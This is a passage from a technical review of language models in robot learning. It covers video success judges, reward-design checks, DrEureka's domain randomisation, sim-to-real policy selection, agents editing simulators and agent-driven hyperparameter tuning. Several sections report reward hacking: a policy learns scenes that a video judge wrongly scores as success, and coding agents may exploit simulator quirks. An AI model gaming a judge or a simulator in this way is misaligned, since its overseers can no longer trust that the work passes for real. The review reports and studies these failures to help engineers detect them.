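I still expect the main finding to hold, because video clearly shows whether a robot is throwing a package or pushing it. Finer distinctions, such as whether a hand is really touching the box, depend on how good the judge is.

### How often are video judges wrong?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether a robot arm had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four.

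The models did well when success depended on which object had moved and badly when it depended on physical contact. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that require precise contact. This suggests that a video judge may be unreliable for checking whether a humanoid has both palms on a box, although the benchmark contains no humanoids. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

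Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Gemma 4, and found that it tended to default to success unless something proved otherwise. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but Gemma reported that the apple was clearly visible inside it. More reasoning did not seem to fix this, since the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

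GPT-5 seems to make the opposite mistake, rejecting successes more often than it accepts failures. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a model that generates robot video, includes a test on 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by real robots, using the same GPT-5 version as Lee and colleagues. GPT-5 recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.78, close to Gemini's. Its mix of errors is better for reward design, because accepting a failure can misdirect the whole search, which is worse than losing a good candidate.

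Even a 10% rate of missed failures is a problem when a program picks the best of many candidates. If eight candidates all fail and the judge errs independently on each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The Reward Design Agent reduces this risk by averaging over several subtasks and three rollouts. But averaging does not help when the same error recurs every time, for example because the camera angle always hides the hands.

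The problem gets worse when the judge's verdict is used as the reward. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm this way on a nut-assembly task. The reward kept rising, but the policy never completed the task. It had learned to produce scenes that the judge wrongly classified as successful. On another task, putting a can in its place, the judge passed 26.1% of the clips in which the robot had not finished, often because the robot had only picked up the can.

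Gumbsch and colleagues then had a second model rewrite the judge's instructions, using three demonstrations with correct labels. False successes on those demonstrations fell to zero, but the judge missed 31.2% of true successes. Policies trained with the stricter judge performed better. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, they succeeded about as often as policies trained with a hand-written success check. A person still had to provide and label the demonstrations.

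A judge trained on robot video may be accurate on a familiar robot but no better than a general model on others. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on 52,598 recorded attempts and reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of a familiar robot model. On recordings from other laboratories and robots, the tuned model was no better than the original at ranking successes above failures (0.890 against 0.900, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). All five specialised judges in FailBench scored below the general models they were built from. A specialised judge may well suit a laboratory that uses one robot and one camera position, but the laboratory should measure the judge's error rate on its own recordings.

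Another remedy is to take a majority vote of several judges. In FailBench, a vote of the best three models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single model in that test, at about three times the cost. The gain was small even though the models mostly failed on different videos, with two models sharing on average only 28% of the errors that either made. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the score by about as much as voting, 2.3 points.

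### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

All of this happens after training, when the computing time is already spent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person looks at pairs of recorded attempts and says which one is better. The program computes the return of each attempt under the proposed reward and discount factor, and counts how often the reward prefers the same one. The result is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

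σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

One example is a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above a parked car, which earns 0. A person who would rather leave the car parked ranks one of the six possible pairs differently from the reward, which gives σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

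For the package task, one recording of a throw and one of a push would be enough to expose a reward function that scores the throw higher. But this test only works if someone has recorded a throw. A reward function can rank every available recording correctly and still give too high a score to a trick that no policy has yet produced.

People seem to design better rewards when they can see this coefficient. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Policies trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designers had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. With five or six people per group, the size of that difference is very uncertain. The task was also still laborious, taking 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient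 and 50 without, so Muslimani and colleagues also developed a smooth version that a program can maximise directly to learn a reward from the preferences.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) combined the coefficient with a video judge to train policies for a racing game. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, and no task metric existed for this goal. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. The program kept the five that agreed best with earlier preferences and trained a policy with each. GPT-4.1 then compared the policies in pairs, and a person commented on the winner.

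The filter probably contributed little, because it predicted results clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences, and a run collected ten per round. The judge did better, agreeing with human experts on 74% of pairs, compared with 79% agreement among the experts themselves. Its agreement was 71% when it had only the logged positions, speeds and other data, and 63% when it had only video. A detailed log of what the robot did, unlike Eureka's training summary, may therefore reveal at least as much as video.

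The person's comments mattered more than the automated selection. All ten runs with the person's comments produced a policy that kept collisions and time off the track within the limits set by Sony's champion-level racing policy. Only three of ten did when a language model wrote the comments instead. A simpler version with human comments but only one reward per round succeeded in eight.

Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026), an open-source system built with Ludo Robotics, uses both code and video to judge trained policies. One language model writes the reward and another writes a program that judges the result. After training, this program and a vision-language model each assess the policy, and a further step combines their verdicts. If the policy fails, an agent diagnoses the problem, rewrites the reward and can change the hyperparameters. The project's documentation describes the design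 but gives no success rates.

It makes sense to combine simulator checks with a video judge because they catch different errors. A simulator can calculate exactly whether a hand is touching a package, which a video judge often gets wrong. Video can reveal that the robot threw the package, even if nobody thought to forbid throwing. Once someone has seen the throw, a few lines of code can rule it out by limiting the package's speed and requiring contact from both hands. Lee and colleagues included the hands in the reward but did not change the benchmark's success check, so a thrown package would still pass it.

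## How does a language model choose what to randomise in the simulator, and does the result work on real robots?

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for a real robot only if someone picks suitable ranges for the simulated physics, and a range can be too narrow or too wide.

### Too narrow and too wide

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained policies for a 19 kg two-legged robot and tested them in simulation with a 15 kg load. A policy trained with extra loads of up to 3 kg toppled backwards almost at once and completed 3% of its test segments. A policy trained with loads of up to 20 kg scored 0%, even though the test load was well within its training range. It had learned to walk on its knees to stay stable under every load it might meet, which the researchers counted as a failure. On the real robot, the policy trained with up to 3 kg failed every trial,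 both with the load and on an oil-coated plastic sheet.

A wide range usually harms performance less than that. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of randomisation ranges for a 100 kg humanoid. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow set, 0.27 m/s with the wide set and 0.20 m/s with a set in between.

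*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to measure the robot first and randomise only what remains uncertain. Estimating the simulator's parameters from recordings of the robot is called system identification. It worked well for Dai and colleagues' loaded robot, where a policy trained with the estimated values completed 96% of its segments. But on a slippery simulated floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the same procedure estimated 0.89, and the resulting policy completed no segments. Recordings can only be used to estimate a parameter accurately if it visibly affects the recorded motion.

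### Searching for ranges before language models

Researchers had automated parts of the choice of what to randomise before anyone used a language model for it. Automatic domain randomisation widens each range for as long as the policy still performs well enough in simulation. It needs no robot, so nothing stops a range from growing far beyond the values found in any real floor or motor.

Other methods choose the randomisation ranges using results from the real robot. In the cross-entropy method, a program draws several sets of ranges from a probability distribution, trains a policy with each and runs the policies on the robot. It then shifts the distribution towards the sets that did best and repeats. Bayesian optimisation, which URDP uses for reward weights, can also choose the next set of ranges from the real-world results. Each set requires a training run and a robot trial, and the early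 policies may be dangerous to run. A person still has to choose the parameters and the starting values.

### How DrEureka sets the ranges

DrEureka uses GPT-4's general knowledge of physics, rather than a search, to choose what to randomise. It needs no real-world trials until it has the final policies. It has three stages.

The first stage is a Eureka search with extra safety instructions. For the Go1, Ma and colleagues asked for a forward speed of 2 m/s and also told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot. They asked for a level torso about 0.34 m above the ground, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. The final reward multiplies five terms:

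R = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5d) · L · exp(−0.1c)

v is the forward speed, h is the torso height, d measures how far the body tilts, and c is the size of the change between successive actions. L is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, speed cannot make up for bad posture. A robot whose torso is 20 cm too low loses 63% of its reward however fast it runs.

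Without the safety instructions, GPT-4 wrote a reward for speed with penalties for abrupt actions and body rotation. In simulation, the resulting policy reached 1.83 m/s, compared with 1.70 m/s for the safer reward, when neither used randomisation. But the simulated robot dragged three feet and its hip along the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

GPT-4's safer reward was also easier to learn from. It gives a robot standing still e⁻², or about 14%, of the maximum for speed, whereas the squared formula in the human-written reward gives it almost nothing. This probably explains why training with the human-written reward made little progress in simulation without a curriculum of rising speeds, while training with GPT-4's reward did not need one.

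In the second stage, a program measures how far each physics parameter can change before the first policy stops working. It runs the policy with a spread of values for one parameter while leaving the others at their defaults. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still meets a success criterion become that parameter's limits. Ma and colleagues call the result a reward-aware physics prior. It takes little compute because it requires no further training.

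In the third stage, GPT-4 receives these limits and a description of the task, and writes a range for each parameter it wants to randomise, with its reasons. The instructions warn that more randomisation makes the task harder to learn and that the ranges need not cover most of what is allowed. Ma and colleagues sampled 16 such configurations and trained policies with each. They print one of the 16, from which these examples come:

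| Parameter | Values tested | Limits found | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Restitution (bounciness) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Motor strength, relative to normal | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Shift in the centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |

The test did not narrow the range for friction, because the policy passed at both ends of the scale. No robot can run on a frictionless floor, so the pass at 0 probably reflects how the simulator combines the friction of the foot with that of the floor. GPT-4 then cut the range to between 0.5 and 5, explaining that this would cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. The upper end is still high compared with the 1.25 used by Rudin and colleagues, or even the 1.5 at the top of Dai and colleagues'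 wide range. The test did not narrow the range for restitution either, and GPT-4 kept the lower half because bouncing matters little to a running robot. For the centre of mass, however, the test reduced a range of 20 metres to 20 centimetres.

Testing one parameter at a time misses combinations. A robot may cope with half-strength motors or with 5 kg of extra mass, but not with both together, so the randomisation ranges have to be narrower than the limits found by these tests. It is unclear how much GPT-4 used physical knowledge to narrow them. The printed configuration randomises all 13 available parameters, although GPT-4 was free to leave some out, and 11 of its ranges are between 40% and 60% as wide as the limits. A program that halved every range would have produced similar ranges. Ma and colleagues did not test such a program, which would have been a useful comparison.

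### What happened on the real Go1

Ma and colleagues ran the policies on their 5-metre track. In the table, "safe reward" means the reward GPT-4 wrote when given the safety instructions, and "limits" means the limits found in the second stage.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | None | 0 | 0 |
| Safe reward | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
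| Safe reward | Human | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| Safe reward | Full width of the limits | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| Safe reward | Random ranges within the limits | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| Safe reward | GPT-4, without the limits | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Safe reward | GPT-4, with the limits: average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| Safe reward | GPT-4, with the limits: best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

The average of 1.66 m/s is the fairer figure for DrEureka, because the best configuration was chosen from 16 tested on the same track. The average is 26% above the human design and the best is 39% above it. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 34%, which matches neither. The comparison also somewhat favours DrEureka because its policies only had to run at one speed, while the human design trained a policy to follow a range of commanded speeds.

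Most of the gain over the human design seems to come from the randomisation. Using GPT-4's reward with the human ranges raised the speed only from 1.32 to 1.35 m/s, well within the noise. Using GPT-4's ranges as well raised it to 1.66 m/s. The reward still matters a great deal, as the plain Eureka policy shows, but the human engineers had already written one that worked on the robot.

Choosing randomisation ranges at random within the limits gave a speed of 0.98 m/s, slower than the 1.21 m/s reached without any randomisation. Training on the full width of the limits did better than that, but the real robot used more torque at the hips. Ma and colleagues attribute this overexertion to the very wide friction range.

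The clearest result is that GPT-4 needed the tested limits. When it received only the parameter names, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues scored these failures as zero, so the average implies that the remaining policy ran the full track at about 1.4 m/s. Again, 15 of 16 failed when GPT-4 received untested values, such as a centre of mass up to 10 metres away. GPT-4 could evidently describe what friction does to a running robot, but it was poor at choosing numbers that suited this simulator and this policy. The failures are also some evidence that it was not reproducing the human engineers' published ranges from memory.

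The best policy still beat the human design, or at least matched it, when Ma and colleagues put socks on the robot's feet and when they ran it on artificial grass and an outdoor pavement.

DrEureka also beat the older search methods. With the same limits and 16 configurations in total, the cross-entropy method reached 1.46 m/s and Bayesian optimisation 1.28 m/s. Both used real-world results during the search, which GPT-4 did not have. They also took longer, 10 and 20 hours respectively against 3 for DrEureka, because they had to wait for the results of one batch before choosing the next. However, 16 samples are very few for a numerical search over both ends of 13 ranges. The result supports using GPT-4 to make good first guesses when robot time is scarce, but gives little evidence about which method would win with hundreds of trials.

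### A cube and a yoga ball

The second task used the LEAP hand, a cheap robot hand with 16 joints, which had to turn a cube in its palm for 20 seconds. The policy's only input was the joint angles. With the human design, the hand turned the cube by 3.24 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's configurations averaged 4.67 radians, and the best reached 9.39, almost three times the human design's result.

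However, the human design never dropped the cube, while DrEureka's policies held it for an average of only 16.3 of the 20 seconds. An engineer who picked one of the 16 configurations at random might well have ended up with a worse controller than the human one.

People also contributed more to this task. They set the values to test by hand instead of using the general-purpose scales, and the test left most of those values unchanged. They also followed the textbook approach of measuring first, by weighing the real cube and putting its mass, 46 grams, in the prompt. GPT-4 then randomised the mass only between 40 and 50 grams.

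No human design existed for the third task, in which the Go1 had to balance and walk on a yoga ball 34 inches across. The simulator could model the ball only as a rigid sphere. Ma and colleagues described this mismatch in the prompt, and GPT-4 chose wide ranges for the ball's bounciness and friction but varied the motor strength by only 5% either way. The robot stayed on the real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, longer than the 10.7 seconds in simulation, where random disturbances made the task harder. In the lab, a strap at the robot's height connected it to a person at the centre of the area. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot once kept going for more than four minutes over grass and pavement.

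This is an impressive demonstration, but it included no comparison with other randomisation ranges or with an engineer's attempt. It also depended on an existing neural network, trained on logs from a real robot, to predict the motors' torque. It shows that the method can produce a working controller for a new task, but not how much the randomisation contributed.

### Choosing a policy before it runs on the robot

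Ma and colleagues had to run all 16 configurations on the robot to find out which was best. They explain that they could not choose it in simulation because each policy had trained under its own version of the physics, so the scores were not comparable. They list the lack of a selection method among the system's limitations. This limitation is serious because, although the design is automated, a laboratory still has to risk running 16 unknown policies on its hardware.

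Running every policy in one common set of simulated conditions that none of them had trained on could make the scores comparable, but it is hard to know which conditions resemble the real robot. Two studies suggest that a simulation rebuilt from the real scene can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulation ranked three policies in the same order as tests on the real robot did for both tasks, although its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. The errors were much larger in *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes automatically. Three policies for stacking dishes had success rates of 100%, 100% and 40% on the robot but 34%, 64% and 0% in simulation.

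Both results involve manipulation policies trained on human demonstrations, with only a few policies per task. With three policies, a random ranking is correct one time in six. The policies also came from quite different model families, so they were easier to tell apart than 16 versions of the same walking controller would be.

The same problem arises within a single training run. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, point out that the reward stops rising at some point but keeps fluctuating, which leaves thousands of saved versions that look about equally good. In their experience, engineers try a few on the robot and keep one that works. They propose ranking the versions by a pessimistic estimate instead. If q(s) is how often the policy visits state s in simulation and ψ(s) is the reward there, the estimate is the lowest value of

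Σ ψ(s)ρ(s), subject to Σ (ρ(s)²/q(s) − ρ(s)) ≤ k,

where ρ is another set of visiting frequencies that sums to 1. In words, it is the average reward if reality differs from the simulation in the most harmful way, with k limiting the size of the difference. A policy that does well on average but has some very bad moments drops in the ranking.

Khor and Weng report that this predicted real walking performance better than the plain simulation score did. They also offer a proof that it can never rank worse, but one step requires the pessimistic frequencies to reduce the spread of rewards, which they don't always do. For example, if a policy is falling in 1% of its states, giving those states more weight increases the spread. The method may still be useful, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

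### Scoring the simulator by its pictures

DrEureka's language model never receives any information from the real robot. Several systems from 2026 add some, at first in the form of images. Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DexSim2Real*, asked GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to compare a rendered picture of the simulation with photographs of the real set-up and rate its realism from 1 to 10. A numerical search then adjusts the distribution of the simulator's parameters to maximise

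average realism score + 0.3 × entropy.

The entropy term measures how spread out the distribution is. Without it, the search could settle on a single realistic-looking simulation, and the policy would train on too little variety. The parameters include friction, mass, lighting, surface texture and camera position.

On six tasks with a real arm and hand, the system succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for DrEureka. Two evaluators judged the trials without knowing which method they were watching. When random numbers replaced the realism scores, success fell to 67.1%, so the scores evidently carried useful information.

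The information probably did not concern physics, because a still picture shows lighting and texture well but almost nothing about friction or weight. The policy works from camera images, so more realistic pictures would help it even if the physics stayed wrong. Zeng and colleagues did not test the visual and physical parameters separately.

The margin over DrEureka is also hard to interpret, because the full system has touch sensors and a training curriculum too. With hand-set randomisation instead of the realism scores, it reached 65.8%, about the same as DrEureka. The 78.2% is the best of four results with different weights on the entropy term, so it is somewhat optimistic.

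Video is a better source for physics because it shows how things move. In *Vid2Sid*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same commands to a robot and its simulation, recorded both and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the videos. The model explains the difference, for example that the simulated part swings too fast, and proposes new values for friction, damping or stiffness. The program repeats this ten times and keeps the values with the smallest measured error. They tested it on a robot finger and a soft tentacle. When a second simulation with known parameters stood in for the real robot, the estimates were off by less than 13% on average, compared with 28% to 98% for standard search methods. This is system identification rather than randomisation, and they did not train policies with the estimated values.

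### Letting an agent correct the simulator

In the newest systems, an agent can edit the simulator's code as well as its numbers. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write control programs for a robot arm. After each real attempt, the agent replays the same program in simulation and changes the simulator until the replay reproduces the relevant behaviour. It then tries several repairs to the program in simulation before using the robot again. With about ten minutes of robot time per task, the programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials, compared with 3 of 30 for the best alternative. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), a system for two-handed manipulation, also feeds discrepancies from each real run back into the simulation, and the program randomises whatever calibration leaves uncertain.

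In SimEX, the agent alone decides whether the simulator is good enough. This is risky because coding agents tend to treat a simulator as the full truth about a task and may exploit its quirks, as *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns.

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) added an automatic check. Its agents design small robots from toy-like bricks, motors and 3D-printed parts, and write a fixed sequence of motor commands to get each robot over an obstacle. Fifteen designs passed in the first simulator, which used public data about the parts, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts.

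Nehme and colleagues then had an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, improve the simulator. It requested bench tests, one of which showed that a friction pin holds 4.5 N·mm, not the assumed 24.5. It also compared videos of real runs with their simulations and added missing effects such as slipping gears. A change was kept only if the simulator reproduced the outcomes of the training videos and remained accurate on a separate set. With the improved simulator, 66% of new designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course.

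Designs that still failed on the two easier levels went back to their agents with the video. An agent could then change at most two existing parameters in its own copy of the simulator, add one new parameter and write up to 150 lines of code. The program accepted the change only if the design now failed in simulation too. In one case, spoked wheels had spun uselessly against a ridge, so the agent lowered the friction between plastic and ridge from 0.39 to 0.30. The agent could also give a range for any value the video left uncertain. Its new design then had to pass at least three of five simulations with values drawn from those ranges, which amounts to using domain randomisation as a test.

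After one round of this, the share of simulated successes that also succeeded on the real course rose from 73% to 93% on those levels. Nehme and colleagues do not separate the effect of the simulator changes from that of redesigning after watching the failure, but they think the redesign accounts for most of the gain.

The check is also easy to pass. A change that made every surface too slippery would pass, because the failed design would fail again. The earlier stage reduced this risk by testing changes on other filmed runs, but the later stage did not include that test. Adding it would take only some simulation time, since Nehme and colleagues already had 461 videos.

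None of these three agent systems trains a policy by reinforcement learning. An agent can rewrite a short control program in minutes, but a learned policy needs a new training run after every correction to the physics. Finding the right correction may also be hard. HARBOR does train policies, and Li and colleagues attribute most of its failures in one simulator to physics parameters that the agent struggled to find.

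## Do agents tune hyperparameters better than standard search methods?

Programs could tune hyperparameters long before language models could write code. PPO's learning rate, discount factor and number of steps per update are numbers, so a program can try different values, train a policy with each and compare the policies on the task metric. An agent that tunes hyperparameters therefore has to compete with good algorithms, whereas one that writes rewards mostly replaces a person's trial and error.

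The direct comparisons come from other kinds of machine learning, mainly training language models and classifiers. HARBOR does tune the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3 for simulated robots, but as one stage of a larger pipeline.

### How standard search works

Random search draws every setting independently from its range, trains with each set of draws and keeps the best. It doesn't use earlier results to choose new settings, but this also means the runs can happen in parallel on as many machines as are free.

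Bayesian optimisation, which URDP uses for reward weights, does learn from earlier runs. Its statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a score μ(x) for any untried combination of settings x and gives the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction. An acquisition function combines the two. A simple one is

α(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x).

The program runs the combination with the highest α, adds the result to its data and repeats. With a larger κ, it tries unexplored regions more often. TPE, a popular related method, sorts past trials into good and bad ones and proposes values that are common among the good ones and rare among the bad ones. CMA-ES draws its trials from a bell-shaped distribution and, like the cross-entropy method, moves that distribution towards the trials with the best results.

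Hyperband saves computing time by stopping weak runs early. It trains many configurations briefly, keeps perhaps the best third, trains those for three times as long and repeats. Because some configurations start slowly but finish well, it also runs this procedure with fewer configurations and a longer first round.

Population-based training changes hyperparameters during training. It trains a group of policies in parallel and periodically replaces the weak ones with copies of a strong one, keeping the strong policy's network but making small random changes to its hyperparameters. This produces a schedule, such as a learning rate that falls over time.

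All of these methods follow rules fixed before the first run. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* that a person tuning by hand changes approach as results come in. An agent can do the same. It can see from a learning curve how a run went wrong and find a bug in the training code that no hyperparameter setting would fix. It also has knowledge from its training text. For example, it may already know Rudin and colleagues' finding that PPO struggles with fewer than about 25 steps per robot in each update, whereas random search would waste runs on such values.

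### When there are only five trials

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan et al., 2026) tests how well agents tune hyperparameters when trials are scarce. Its 30 tasks come from public machine-learning repositories. Each task starts with a baseline run. The agent then gets five trials, each with about 10% of the original training budget. Before each trial, it sees all earlier settings, results and logs, and picks new values from a fixed list. A score of 0 matches the baseline, and 1 matches the result reported in the repository or its paper. The benchmark limits each task's score to between −1 and 1.

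On one task, training a network to classify the nodes of a graph, the baseline reached 83.5% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first changed four settings at once, and accuracy fell to 82.2%. It then returned to the baseline and raised only the learning rate, which gave 83.8%. Adding shortcut connections between the network's layers raised accuracy to 85.2%, and the agent kept those settings for the last two trials. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, reached 85.0% on its first trial but kept changing the settings and finished at 81.0%.

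The table gives the scores of all 12 agents and three conventional methods, averaged over the three reinforcement-learning tasks and over all 30 tasks.

| Method | RL, last trial | RL, best of five | All tasks, last trial | All tasks, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.408 | 0.621 | 0.175 | 0.316 |
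| Kimi-2.6 | 0.466 | 0.486 | 0.110 | 0.261 |
| **Random search** | 0.124 | 0.481 | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| **TPE** | 0.192 | 0.426 | −0.113 | 0.298 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.306 | 0.413 | 0.130 | 0.197 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 0.074 | 0.404 | 0.018 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.349 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| **BOHB variant** | 0.260 | 0.305 | 0.018 | 0.291 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 | 0.299 | 0.030 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.158 | 0.194 | 0.024 | 0.125 |
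| Gemma2-2B | 0.005 | 0.125 | −0.001 | 0.089 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.112 | 0.228 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.080 | 0.235 |

Huai and colleagues base their main ranking on the last trial, even when an earlier one was better, and GPT-5.5 leads random search by 0.339. This puts random search at a disadvantage, because its fifth trial is just another random draw. In practice, anyone using random search would keep the best of the five trials, which reduces GPT-5.5's lead to 0.022 (95% interval −0.116 to 0.156), so the benchmark does not show which of the two is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead of 0.144 is more convincing, but it ran the benchmark only once.

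On the reinforcement-learning tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do much better than random search by either measure, but eight of the 12 agents do worse than it on the best-of-five measure. The three tasks are a room-selection task, a bandit problem (repeatedly choosing between options with unknown payoffs) and the number puzzle 2048, and none involves a robot. GPT-5.5 was close to perfect on the first two but won no games of 2048 in its first four trials, while Qwen3-8B won 32% from its first trial onwards. With only three tasks, one lucky or unlucky result changes the average a lot.

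Having only five trials also put the more sophisticated conventional methods at a disadvantage. TPE had almost no data to fit its model. BOHB normally combines model-based proposals with Hyperband, which stops weak runs early, but it could not do that here because every trial had the same length.

### When there are hundreds

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared methods for tuning the training of a small language model. Each method had 24 hours on a graphics processor, enough for about 300 five-minute trials in most cases. Most methods could change only a fixed list of 14 settings, while some agents could edit the training code freely. The score is the model's prediction error in bits per byte (lower is better), averaged over three seeds. The starting configuration scored about 0.991.

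| Method | May change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

With the fixed list, the Qwen agent barely improved on the starting point. It made small changes in one narrow region and did worse than random search, even though 56% of random search's trials ran out of memory. A stronger model might have done better, since Qwen3.5-27B is a mid-sized open model and ran with reasoning off. Free access to the code helped Qwen considerably. Opus 4.6 with the same access practically tied with TPE.

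The best result came from combining CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal, CMA-ES's current estimates and the recent results, and can substitute its own settings. CMA-ES learns from every result, including those from the model's settings. A model with 0.8 billion parameters was enough for the combination to match TPE.

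In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Yitao Li (2026) found that agents mainly reduce the number of trials needed. When fine-tuning a small language model, an agent reached 92.4% accuracy after about nine training runs on average, while TPE, a standard search method, reached 92.2% after 20. Most of the agent's gain came from its first proposal. On an image-classification task, 60% of random search's trials failed and none of the agent's did. Yet the best of 30 random trials scored 85.5%, slightly above the agent's average of 85.2%, so avoiding bad settings does not necessarily lead to better final ones.

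### Letting a conventional optimiser finish the job

If an agent's advantage lies in its first few guesses, it should be possible to stop using the agent after them. Chen, Tan and colleagues tested this in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (October 2026). Black-box optimisation (BBO) means searching for the best input to a function when only its outputs are visible. Their benchmark covers hyperparameter tuning, database tuning, chip layout, molecule design and artificial mathematical functions. The agent used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and could write its own analysis code between trials.

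| Who controls the search | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent for the first part, then TuRBO | 0.570 |
| Agent throughout | 0.569 |
| Agent for the first part, then a Gaussian process | 0.524 |
| Agent adjusting a Gaussian-process optimiser | 0.516 |
| TuRBO throughout | 0.475 |
| Fixed Gaussian process throughout | 0.451 |

TuRBO is a form of Bayesian optimisation that concentrates on one region and enlarges or shrinks it depending on progress. Switching from the agent to TuRBO worked as well as continuing with the agent, and avoided further language-model fees.

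The scoring rule favours a fast start. It gives 70% of the weight to the best result so far, averaged over the whole search, and 30% to the final result, so a method that starts badly scores lower even if it reaches the same final result as another. This suits a laboratory that may have to stop early, but it may make the agent's lead look larger than a comparison of final results would.

On the hyperparameter tasks alone, the agent scored 0.554, against 0.432 for the Gaussian process, 0.344 for TPE and 0.273 for random search. Much of the agent's advantage seems to come from knowing what the settings mean. When Chen and colleagues hid the names of the task and its variables on six practical problems, the agent's average fell from 0.595 to 0.465. But this knowledge cannot explain the whole advantage, because the agent also beat TuRBO, by 0.661 to 0.592, on the artificial functions, whose variables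 have no meaning.

Brunzema and colleagues saw a similar effect of prior knowledge with Sara, an agent that steers a Bayesian optimiser and can override its proposals. Sara matched the standard methods without prior knowledge of the problem and beat them when given some in plain language. But access to such an optimiser doesn't always help. When Chen and colleagues gave their agent similar tools, its average fell slightly, from 0.589 to 0.574 with a basic version and to 0.538 with a fuller one.

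### Changing the settings during training

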